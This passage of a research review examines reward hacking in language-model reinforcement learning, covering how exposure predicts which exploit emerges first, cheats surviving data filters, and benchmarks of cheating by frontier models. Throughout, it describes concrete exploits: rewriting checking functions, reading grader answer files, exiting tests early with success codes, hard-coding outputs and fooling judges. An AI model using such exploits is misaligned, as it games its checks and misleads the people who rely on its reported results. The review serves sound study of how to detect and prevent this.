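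### Tasks with no result to reward

Some tasks produce no result in time to check, however good the check would be. A forecast of events thirty years away can't be graded for thirty years. Ought writes that gathering outcomes for such tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", and its examples include predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, designing government policy and doing alignment research.

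If a developer instead rewarded something that arrives sooner, such as how convincing experts find the forecast, a model could learn to raise that rating as the models in the 2024 study did, by arguing better for the same mistakes. Ought also worried that quick feedback would lead to AI systems that are good at persuading people in short conversations and predicting the next 30 minutes, while advice about the next 30 years lagged behind.

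Its proposed solution is to break long tasks into short steps that people can approve or reject now. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, for instance, a system could check whether each study addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial and how likely it is to be biased. For tasks like these, step approval doesn't have to beat a reliable outcome reward, since none exists. But without results, it is also hard to tell whether the approved steps lead to good forecasts.

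## Which exploits a model finds during training

A flaw in a grader has no effect on training until the policy submits an output that exploits it. For example, the policy that Huang and colleagues trained never exploited their original small judge's vulnerability to lone symbols. A list of a judge's flaws is therefore a poor guide to which one, if any, a policy will learn to exploit.

### Propensity, false positives and exposure

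Two quantities determine how often an exploit earns reward at the start of training. The policy's *propensity* is how often it produces the exploit before the run begins. The other quantity is the grader's false-positive rate for that exploit. Their product is the *exposure*:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per update. It uses one exploit in 4% of them, and the grader accepts 20% of those, so about 2 responses per update earn a reward. It uses another exploit in 0.3% of responses, and the grader accepts 90% of those, so about 0.7 per update earn a reward. The first exploit earns rewards about three times as often, even though the grader is much better at catching it.

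In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted that a policy would first exploit whichever flaw had the highest exposure. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judging model compared each response with the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward. They used seven judges and looked for 14 known patterns that fool such judges without containing any real mathematics, including stray symbols, gibberish, empty openings and bare assertions that the answer is correct.

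The researchers measured both factors before training. For the false-positive rate, they submitted each pattern to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. For propensity, they sampled thousands of responses from the policy. The original policy used the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they took 2,000 of its correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned it on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these rates across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every rate. This kept propensity independent of how easily a pattern fooled the judges.

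Four judges accounted for 24 of the 36 main runs, 12 on hard problems and 12 on easy ones. Three more judges, held back to test whether the results carried over, accounted for 9 runs on hard problems. The last 3 runs were controls that started from a policy without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 updates. A pattern counted as exploited when, at two checks in a row, the share of test responses that used it, were wrong and got past the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points.

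### Predicting the first exploit

The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In 5 of those runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

| Measure | Runs where it ranked the first exploited pattern top | Chance that an exploited pattern scores above an unexploited one |
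|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges. In these runs, the false-positive rate alone does nearly as well as exposure, so auditing only the judge would identify most dangerous patterns. Such an audit would be unreliable for patterns that the judge readily accepts but the policy rarely produces.

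Two of the judges were versions of Huang and colleagues' small judge, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

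Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten further runs before training them. In six runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the model would find one pattern first, while either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The model found the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six runs. In the other four, they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three.

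Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The number of updates before it began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. According to the fitted curve, exploitation begins after about 140 updates for a pattern that starts with 2 rewarded responses per update, and after about 70 for one that starts with 4. This would make sense if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads, although the actual number of rewards ranged from 234 to 804.

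### Why only the hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On the easy problems, which that policy had solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with high exposure never became common.

The likely reason is the way GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a fraction *q* of the responses in a group of eight, an accepted response is 1 − *q* above the average. Dividing by the sample standard deviation, √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7), gives it an advantage of

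√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. The formula therefore gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. The patterns fooled the judges about 15% of the time on both sets, but each success on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage.

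Here too, a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's responses as a whole. A 60% pass rate is far above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, where training would discourage the pattern. The same condition explains the one failed prediction in the blocked runs, where the predicted pattern passed 30% of the time, barely above the average of 26%, and never spread.

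The two sets of problems also came from different sources, which may explain some of the result. But *Kevin* (2025) reports something similar in a project where nobody had planted an exploit. The researchers were training models to write programs for graphics processors, and an early 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. They suspected that the copies were the only responses in their groups to earn any reward, and so got disproportionately large advantages. They switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it found other shortcuts.

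### When a better-paid exploit takes over

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern later replaced the first. In one pair of runs, the policy initially used the first pattern in about 2.5% of responses and the second in about 0.6%. The judge accepted the first 69% of the time and the second 86% of the time. Use of the first pattern began rising sharply at update 40 in both runs. Use of the second did so at update 50 in one run and update 170 in the other, and the second had replaced the first by the end of both.

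At the start of these runs, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses. It accepted both patterns at far higher rates, so the more common one was rewarded more often. But once that pattern made up most of each group, the average rose towards its own acceptance rate of 69%, and it had almost no advantage left. The other pattern, at 86%, was still above average. In all six runs with a later exploit, the later one had the higher false-positive rate.

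This can happen only if the policy keeps producing the higher-reward pattern. In one run, the policy had stopped producing it by the time that pattern would have had an advantage, and the first pattern remained dominant.

When one exploit is blocked, a model can therefore adopt another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had come first in two earlier runs, a different pattern took off only 10 and 20 updates later than the original had. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, saw a similar switch in a 14-billion-parameter model learning to program. Their test suite had three weaknesses, and after the model had learned to cheat, they fixed two without telling it. Within 60 updates, 85% to 91% of its cheating used the remaining weakness.

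### What the planted patterns leave uncertain

Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model, short training runs and a fixed list of known patterns. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would likely include by accident. The six runs in which they made up 3% to 3.8% are more realistic.

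None of the three control runs led to exploitation, which supports the claim that a policy has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, but the runs lasted only 300 updates. Even if a judge had accepted all of the original policy's patterns, they would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per update. At that rate, the fitted curve predicts that exploitation would start after more than 10,000 updates. For comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates.

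*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company report from Prime Intellect, describes a test in which a 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. A word that appeared in 7.81% of stories before training appeared in half of them after 11 updates. A word that started at 0.31%, about 25 times rarer, took 45 updates, only about four times as long. A word that started at 0.16% was in 47.7% of stories after 100 updates and still spreading. Prime Intellect concluded that rare exploits spread slowly but are still a risk.

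Starting rates are also less useful for comparing one training run with another. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which small models could cheat on programming problems. Some policies that cheated more often before training took longer to reach the point where half their responses were cheats. Training on easy problems first tended to bring that point forward. So did sampling more responses per problem, probably because the policy was more likely to come across the exploit. A developer may be able to use exposure to predict which exploit will come first in a particular run, but how quickly it spreads depends on the rest of the training setup.

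### Cheating that survives a filter

Lyu and colleagues deliberately planted exploits in the fine-tuning data, but *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how exploits can get there by accident.

The task is based on Countdown, a game where the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model gets two files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with a function that checks the answer. It has to return edited versions of both.

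This lets the researchers calculate two rewards. The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned checking function accepts the returned answer. The *true reward* is 1 only if the answer reaches the original target with the original numbers. The researchers trained the model on the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only to measure what the model had learned. A response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a cheat. Few training environments allow cheats to be counted this exactly, but this one also makes cheating unusually easy because the model has to return the checking function along with its answer.

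The team first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, even though cheating would have earned them the same reward.

Next, the team fine-tuned the models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, as developers often do. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions. When it couldn't solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the checking function to accept anything. The team kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the check, which is also common practice. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats.

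An outcome filter can't remove successful cheats, because they pass the check by definition. The filter removed only solutions that failed, so if anything it slightly raised the proportion of cheats. An outcome reward has the same limitation, but here the limitation affected the data that determined the policy's initial behavior.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, though neither had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning. When the team removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating rate stayed near zero, which is strong evidence that those few examples were the cause. Other models cheated less with the same fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

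Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant models had just seen too few cheats by fine-tuning three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Higher proportions generally led to earlier cheating. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every proportion. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 19% and 40% respectively with the lowest proportion, and at 45% to 52% with the higher ones.

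The lowest dose contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the original set, but it had a much larger effect on Llama-3.2-3B. The proportion of cheats may therefore matter more than the number, though the sets also differed in size, so this comparison is only suggestive. Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% without any fine-tuning, so a set with 95% honest solutions may have protected it somewhat.

### What the models lost, and what carried over

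As Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat, they solved fewer puzzles honestly. In the two models that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, honest solving stopped improving around the time cheating began. An honest solution earns the same reward as a cheat, but rewriting the checking function works on every puzzle, including those the model can't solve.

The fine-tuning examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the checking function, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which cheated without having seen any examples, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

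The team then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and showed them a few of the tests. Another model checked the programs that passed those tests for cheating, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with people's. The proportion of cheats rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

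On the new problems, the models mostly hard-coded the expected outputs, which they had not learned to do in the number game. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. But the prompts for the two tasks were very similar, and both said that only passing the test would earn a reward, so the models may have learned something narrower, such as how to respond to prompts of that kind.

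### Does reward create exploits or amplify them?

Some researchers think outcome rewards mainly amplify bad habits the model already has, while others think training can produce new ones. If rewards only amplify existing habits, developers could remove much of the risk by cleaning up the earlier training data and measuring the model's habits before reinforcement learning. A clean starting model offers much less protection if training can create new exploits.

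Both experiments support amplification, at least in small models. None of Lyu and colleagues' unseeded controls learned to exploit the judge, and six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models learned to cheat only with examples of cheating, or not at all. The research group EleutherAI found a similar result in somewhat larger models. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of planted weakness. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these weaknesses very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

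There are apparent counterexamples. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measured a cheating rate of 0.0% on programming tasks before reinforcement learning and 49.8% afterwards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined models of up to 32 billion parameters that take both images and text, and found that cheating was especially common among the responses whose reward had risen during training. So reinforcement learning had added to the cheating, not merely failed to correct existing cheating.

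But neither result shows that training created the exploit from nothing. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a pattern missing from 4,000 sampled responses could still occur in up to 0.075% of responses. At that rate, it could appear more than 50 times in a run as long as theirs, which had 76,800 responses. Methods designed to measure rare exploits are still unreliable. EleutherAI's method prompts the model with the kind of reasoning that leads to exploits, then corrects its estimate for the effect of that prompting. Early in training, it underestimated the true rates by orders of magnitude.

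In a literal sense, training almost has to amplify existing behaviour, because it can only reinforce responses that the policy has produced. It is harder to know whether honest training, or rewards for other behaviour, can make a previously negligible exploit likely enough to appear. Beigi and colleagues have some evidence that this can happen. They gave their 14-billion-parameter model no information about the weaknesses in its test suite, and regularly asked it during training to assess fixed examples of cheating. The model got better at recognising that a program was wrong, then at predicting that the tests would accept it, and then at explaining why. Its ability to explain why passed the researchers' threshold around update 103, about 60 updates before sustained cheating began. If the model used this knowledge to find exploits, its propensity to use them before training would have been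 a poor predictor of its eventual behaviour.

### Larger models search more widely

Large training runs give rare exploits many more chances to appear. An exploit that a policy uses once in a million responses would probably never turn up in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. It would appear about five times in the 5.3 million responses that DeepSeek sampled for R1-Zero, even if training never made it more likely. Larger models may also be able to study their environment and work out an exploit that they weren't already in the habit of using.

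On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, the version trained with outcome rewards, used them in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, treats this as suggestive evidence from a single model family. DeepSeek-V3 already used exploits occasionally, so the increase is also consistent with training amplifying existing behavior.

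Developers have also run into exploits they did not plant. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents trained in environments that accidentally contained the answers. Some agents retrieved the official repair from the project's version history, and others copied a finished version of the program from another folder. The report doesn't establish whether the agents already had a habit of looking for existing answers, as many human programmers do.

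*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned this behaviour and changed the environments. The model evidently picked up the behaviour during reinforcement learning, and some of it had spread from tasks that did have a reviewer. But a behaviour that isn't seen in an earlier version may still occur there occasionally, so this case doesn't show whether the reward created the exploit or amplified it.

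## The effect of task difficulty, task length and capability

During training, an exploit becomes more common relative to the honest method when it passes more often. Making a task harder lowers the honest method's pass rate but may not lower the exploit's, since copying the expected outputs of a hard puzzle takes no more skill than copying those of an easy one. This suggests that exploits come to dominate once solving the task honestly is harder than exploiting it.

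Some researchers test this claim by following a model through training to see which methods become more common. Others give finished models tasks of varying difficulty and count the exploits. If a finished model cheats more on hard tasks, rewards on hard tasks during training may not be the reason. Perhaps it learned to cheat from easy tasks or from its pretraining text, and does so only when it gets stuck.

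### Hard problems during training

The planted exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied fit the claim because they took hold only on hard problems. But an unapproved method can earn reward on a hard problem without becoming more common.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on mathematics problems. They focused on hard problems, which the model solved less than 10% of the time at the start of training. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model found at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs.

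GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind the correct answers from 0 to 5. At the start, the reasoning was worse on the unlearnable problems than on the hard problems the model later learned. During training, the reasoning improved on the learnable problems but stayed poor on the unlearnable ones. In one example, a model had to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all nonnegative. It described this solid as a square with a corner at z = −8, calculated an area of 16² = 256, and divided by 8 without justification to get 32, which is the correct answer.

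The unlearnable problems still lagged behind when the team made sure that every group of eight responses included exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier ones where necessary. This suggests that a shortage of correct answers wasn't the whole explanation. Using groups of 64, training on easier problems first and adding similar problems written by GPT-5 didn't help much either. The researchers suspect that the models represent these problems badly. The updates from correct answers to unlearnable problems had little in common with the updates from other problems, so progress elsewhere didn't carry over.

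These results support only part of the claim. Bad reasoning accounted for more of the successes on hard problems, but it didn't become dominant, because it rarely worked again. By contrast, the phrases that fool a judge in Lyu and colleagues' experiment work on problem after problem. Difficulty therefore helps only repeatable exploits. When Chen and colleagues trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems jumped, but accuracy on held-out problems fell, as one would expect if the model had started to memorise answers.

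The difficulty of an exploit also affects how quickly a model learns it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the answer leaked in the prompt. When the leak was a plain number such as 12, the model earned nearly full reward within a few updates. It took longer when the leak was an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3, and longer still when the expression had more steps.

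### Finished models on harder tasks

For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman gave 13 models four kinds of multi-step work: processing data, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up a program and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. The models could do every task honestly, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Software logged each command and file access, then applied fixed rules to identify exploits. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

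One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in the folder, found one that held the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them in two calls.

Each task also had a hard version, with 2 to 10 times as much data, more adversarial inputs and tighter limits on time and memory. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The exploit rate rose for every model:

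| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
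| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases from zero are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but 13 increases out of 13 are very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate grew by the largest factor for models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose by a factor of 6.5, compared with 1.6 for R1-Zero. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on hard ones.

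The two versions may not offer the same opportunities to cheat, although Thaman says they do. The hard versions contain more decoys, which the paper elsewhere groups with cached answers and grading files as things a model might misuse. A tighter time limit could also push a model towards a shortcut even if the work were no harder.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, kept the exploits fixed and varied difficulty by changing one setting per game. In their test suite, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, they planted a solution file and a bug in the rules of three games, each with five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two. Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, went from three disks to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle went from 5 random shuffles to 50. Five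 models played ten games at each level. In most cases, the share of games with cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

Ten games per level is a small sample, and harder games can also be longer. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 127 moves with seven disks but only 7 with three. Wordle helps separate difficulty from length because its harder levels allow fewer guesses. In a two-guess game, one model read the program's code and found that it completes short guesses with letters from the secret word. The model planned to exploit this, then opened a file called "answer.txt" before guessing. However, even a perfect player would usually lose with only two guesses, so the top level is closer to impossible than difficult.

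The team also kept Wordle the same and made the solution file harder to reach over six levels, from giving its location in the instructions to encrypting it and hiding it among other folders. Three models cheated less and less as the file became harder to reach. The other two opened it every time they were told where it was, and never otherwise. It is debatable whether reading a file that the instructions point to counts as an unendorsed method. But some models still cheated, though less often, when the instructions explicitly forbade hacks.

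### Longer tasks

Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step needs the results of earlier ones. Models rarely cheated in chains of one or two steps. The cheating rate rose moderately up to four steps, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, and then levelled off.

Longer chains offer more chances to cheat. A model with a constant 2% chance of cheating at each step would cheat in 9.6% of five-step chains. But a constant chance would make cheating rise smoothly with length, so it doesn't explain the jump. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one the models can't check for themselves, because the grader tests it on hidden data. If so, the jump depends more on whether models can check their work than on chain length. Moving the hidden check to an earlier step could test this. The jump itself is uncertain, since each model attempted only five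 chains of each length.

A long run also gives a model time to find an exploit and reuse it. When Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, the models often didn't cheat until they had played several games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

Tests become a less reliable guide to whether software works as programming projects get larger. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 projects, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, and the researchers also ran hidden tests that used those features in combination. They treat the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length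 of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The study is better evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of long projects than that agents cheat more on long projects. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of test inputs, but an agent that wrote every feature in good faith and failed to make them work together would also have a gap.

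*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, compares exploits with honest work more directly. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Agents attempted exploits on at least 15 of 20 audited tasks, but none of the exploits earned reward. An exploit that got past these graders might have needed many more tokens.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the cheating?

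Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to isolating the effect of training in that benchmark. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero cheated far more often. Its rate was 11 to 16 percentage points higher in all four kinds of task, so a single unusual task can't explain the difference.

Comparing R1-Zero with V3 still isn't a clean test of reinforcement learning, because everything after pretraining differed. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses, and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero might have learned to cheat from its rewards, or V3 might have learned not to from its examples. Testing the shared base model would help separate these explanations, as would training two copies of it that differed only in whether they received reinforcement learning.

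Thaman found a similar pattern at other companies. At OpenAI, for example, the rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning. But these models also differ in capability and training data. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high rate either. The two Claude 4.5 models that never cheated on the standard tasks were also trained with it.

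A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that a flawed outcome reward can produce an exploit. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which some trains go east and others west, and the model has to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. A simple check accepts the list because it puts every train in the right group. The researchers detect this by renaming the trains and checking the answer again, since a real rule still works after the names change but a list of the old names fails.

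Researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, for about 500 updates. One copy earned reward for passing a simple check, and the other for passing the check with renamed trains. After about update 250, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score on renamed trains levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy had almost no gap throughout. The two runs differed only in the grader, so the experiment identifies a cause of the cheating but doesn't measure the effect of task difficulty.

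### Removing the opportunity

Thaman also tested four changes to the environment, which together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The most effective single change was protecting the grading files and rejecting malformed output, which lowered the rate to 3.8%. Restricting access to other files alone lowered it to 4.1%, checking intermediate steps to 4.4%, and randomising intermediate outputs to 5.2%.

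The models completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, so most of them evidently didn't need the exploits. In the log task, o3 found the records without cheating once the file of answers was gone. This is encouraging for developers who can anticipate the exploits. But the models may have been just as likely to cheat if an exploit had been available, and Thaman expects that more capable models may find subtler ones.

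### Two opposing effects of capability

A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. But it is also better at finding exploits and making them work.

In 2022, researchers experimented with simpler reinforcement learning agents, varying their model size, training time, precision of action and quality of observation. More capable agents often earned more of a flawed reward but less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply.

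The train puzzles show both effects in language models. More than 90% of the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted were in the harder half of the benchmark, which has 500 puzzles. Results on that half for OpenAI's GPT-5 family were:

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of unsolved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 7.5% | 331 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning effort | 17% | 0 | 0% |
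| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 36.5% | 32 | 10% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 59% | 82 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 63.5% | 4 | 2% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 Mini solved over three times as many puzzles honestly, but its use of shortcuts also rose from 0 to 82. The full GPT-5 solved only slightly more puzzles than Mini at high effort, but used about a twentieth as many shortcuts. The ability to solve puzzles honestly can't explain this difference, because GPT-5 rarely used shortcuts even on puzzles it failed to solve. Something else about the models, perhaps their training, must also matter.

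In the large programming projects, too, more capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. But giving the agents more rounds to improve their programs didn't close the gap, and in some settings the gap grew. So extra computation during a task can have a different effect from using a more capable model.

The evidence on scale from training runs is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their experiment with a weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Three frontier models rated the larger models' answers as better, but the share of newly credited criteria that the frontier models rejected grew at about the same rate as in the original experiment. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* found less hacking in larger models, although the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters with an improved reward and clean data. Khalifa and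 colleagues concluded that larger models and models specialised in programming were more vulnerable, but the three models they compared had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest cheated least. All the trained models in these studies are small by frontier standards.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these experiments varied only task difficulty while training a large model. Lyu and colleagues came closest, but their model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

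A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on tasks from a single source, each copy at a different difficulty, so that honest attempts passed, say, 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The same exploit would be available at every level, equally easy to find and equally likely to pass. Researchers would track how often each copy used it during training, then test all the copies on the same new, hard tasks. If a copy trained only on easy tasks still cheated on these, rewards on hard tasks would not be the cause.

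The researchers would then repeat the experiment at several model sizes, up to frontier scale, once with the same tasks for every model and once with difficulty matched so that every model had the same honest pass rate. If larger models cheated less on the same tasks but just as much on the matched ones, capability would be reducing cheating only by making the tasks easier. If they cheated more on the matched tasks, they would be better at exploiting the grader. The matched comparison is closer to how developers train models, since tasks have to get harder as models improve because a task that a model always solves provides no training signal.

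## Cheating and deception in frontier systems, and what caused them

No developer has published an experiment like that on a frontier model. The public evidence about why frontier models cheat comes from accounts of training runs, tests of finished models and investigations of one large incident in July 2026. These sources document plenty of cheating, but only two of the three ways a model can come to cheat involve outcome rewards.

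In *direct reward*, the model performs the act during training and the grader pays for it. In *spread*, training rewards a more general habit, such as searching the test setup for weaknesses, and the model applies the habit somewhere new. In *imitation or inference*, the model copies something it read in its training text, or works out from the prompt and its surroundings that cheating is the way to succeed. The routes make different predictions about a model whose grader never paid for an exploit:

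| Route | Where the cheating comes from | If no exploit had ever earned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | The same act, rewarded earlier | The act would be rare |
| Spread | A related habit, rewarded earlier | The act might remain, if the habit also helps with honest work |
| Imitation or inference | Text, the prompt or other agents | The act would be about as common |

The routes can also combine, as when a few cheats in fine-tuning data gave outcome rewards something to amplify.

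### What each kind of cheating requires

A *shortcut* requires only knowledge of the task, such as where somebody has posted the solution. Most of the cheating OpenAI found in the training runs behind the July incident involved shortcuts, usually looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The company points out that a good agent should sometimes look for shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide during training which ones to punish.

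*Grader exploitation* also requires knowledge of how the score is calculated. Overwriting the expected outputs, for example, requires knowing that the score depends on them.

*Deliberate deception* also requires the model to have some idea of what a checker will look at and conclude. The small models that learned to mislead human evaluators in 2024 didn't necessarily have this knowledge, since training rewarded whatever convinced people. But a model that fakes a record of its work has to know that somebody might read it.

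Trial and error can easily find a shortcut, but is much less likely to produce a convincing false record. Such a record doesn't show that reward taught the model to deceive, because the model could have learned how to make one from any source, including a published paper about the test.

### Two studies of training runs

OpenAI's March 2025 study of a frontier reasoning model is the clearest case of training that directly rewarded cheating. The model earned reward on programming tasks when the tests passed, and it came to use two exploits widely. One ended the program before all the tests had run, with an exit code that the grader counted as success. The other made the testing software skip the tests.

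The strongest evidence is that cheating became rare after OpenAI fixed the underlying bugs. The exploits no longer earned reward, so reward was evidently what had kept them common. The model's plans also tended to appear openly in its reasoning, unless OpenAI penalised it for this. GPT-4o caught 95% of these exploits when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

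The study doesn't establish where the model got the idea for either exploit. Programmers often write about exit codes and skipped tests, so the model may have learned both exploits in pretraining. OpenAI also didn't train a matching copy with a sound grader from the start, which would have shown how often the model tried the exploits when they weren't rewarded.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether cheating spreads to other kinds of behaviour. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about exploits, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable. The exploits included exiting before the tests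 ran and returning an object that counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with.

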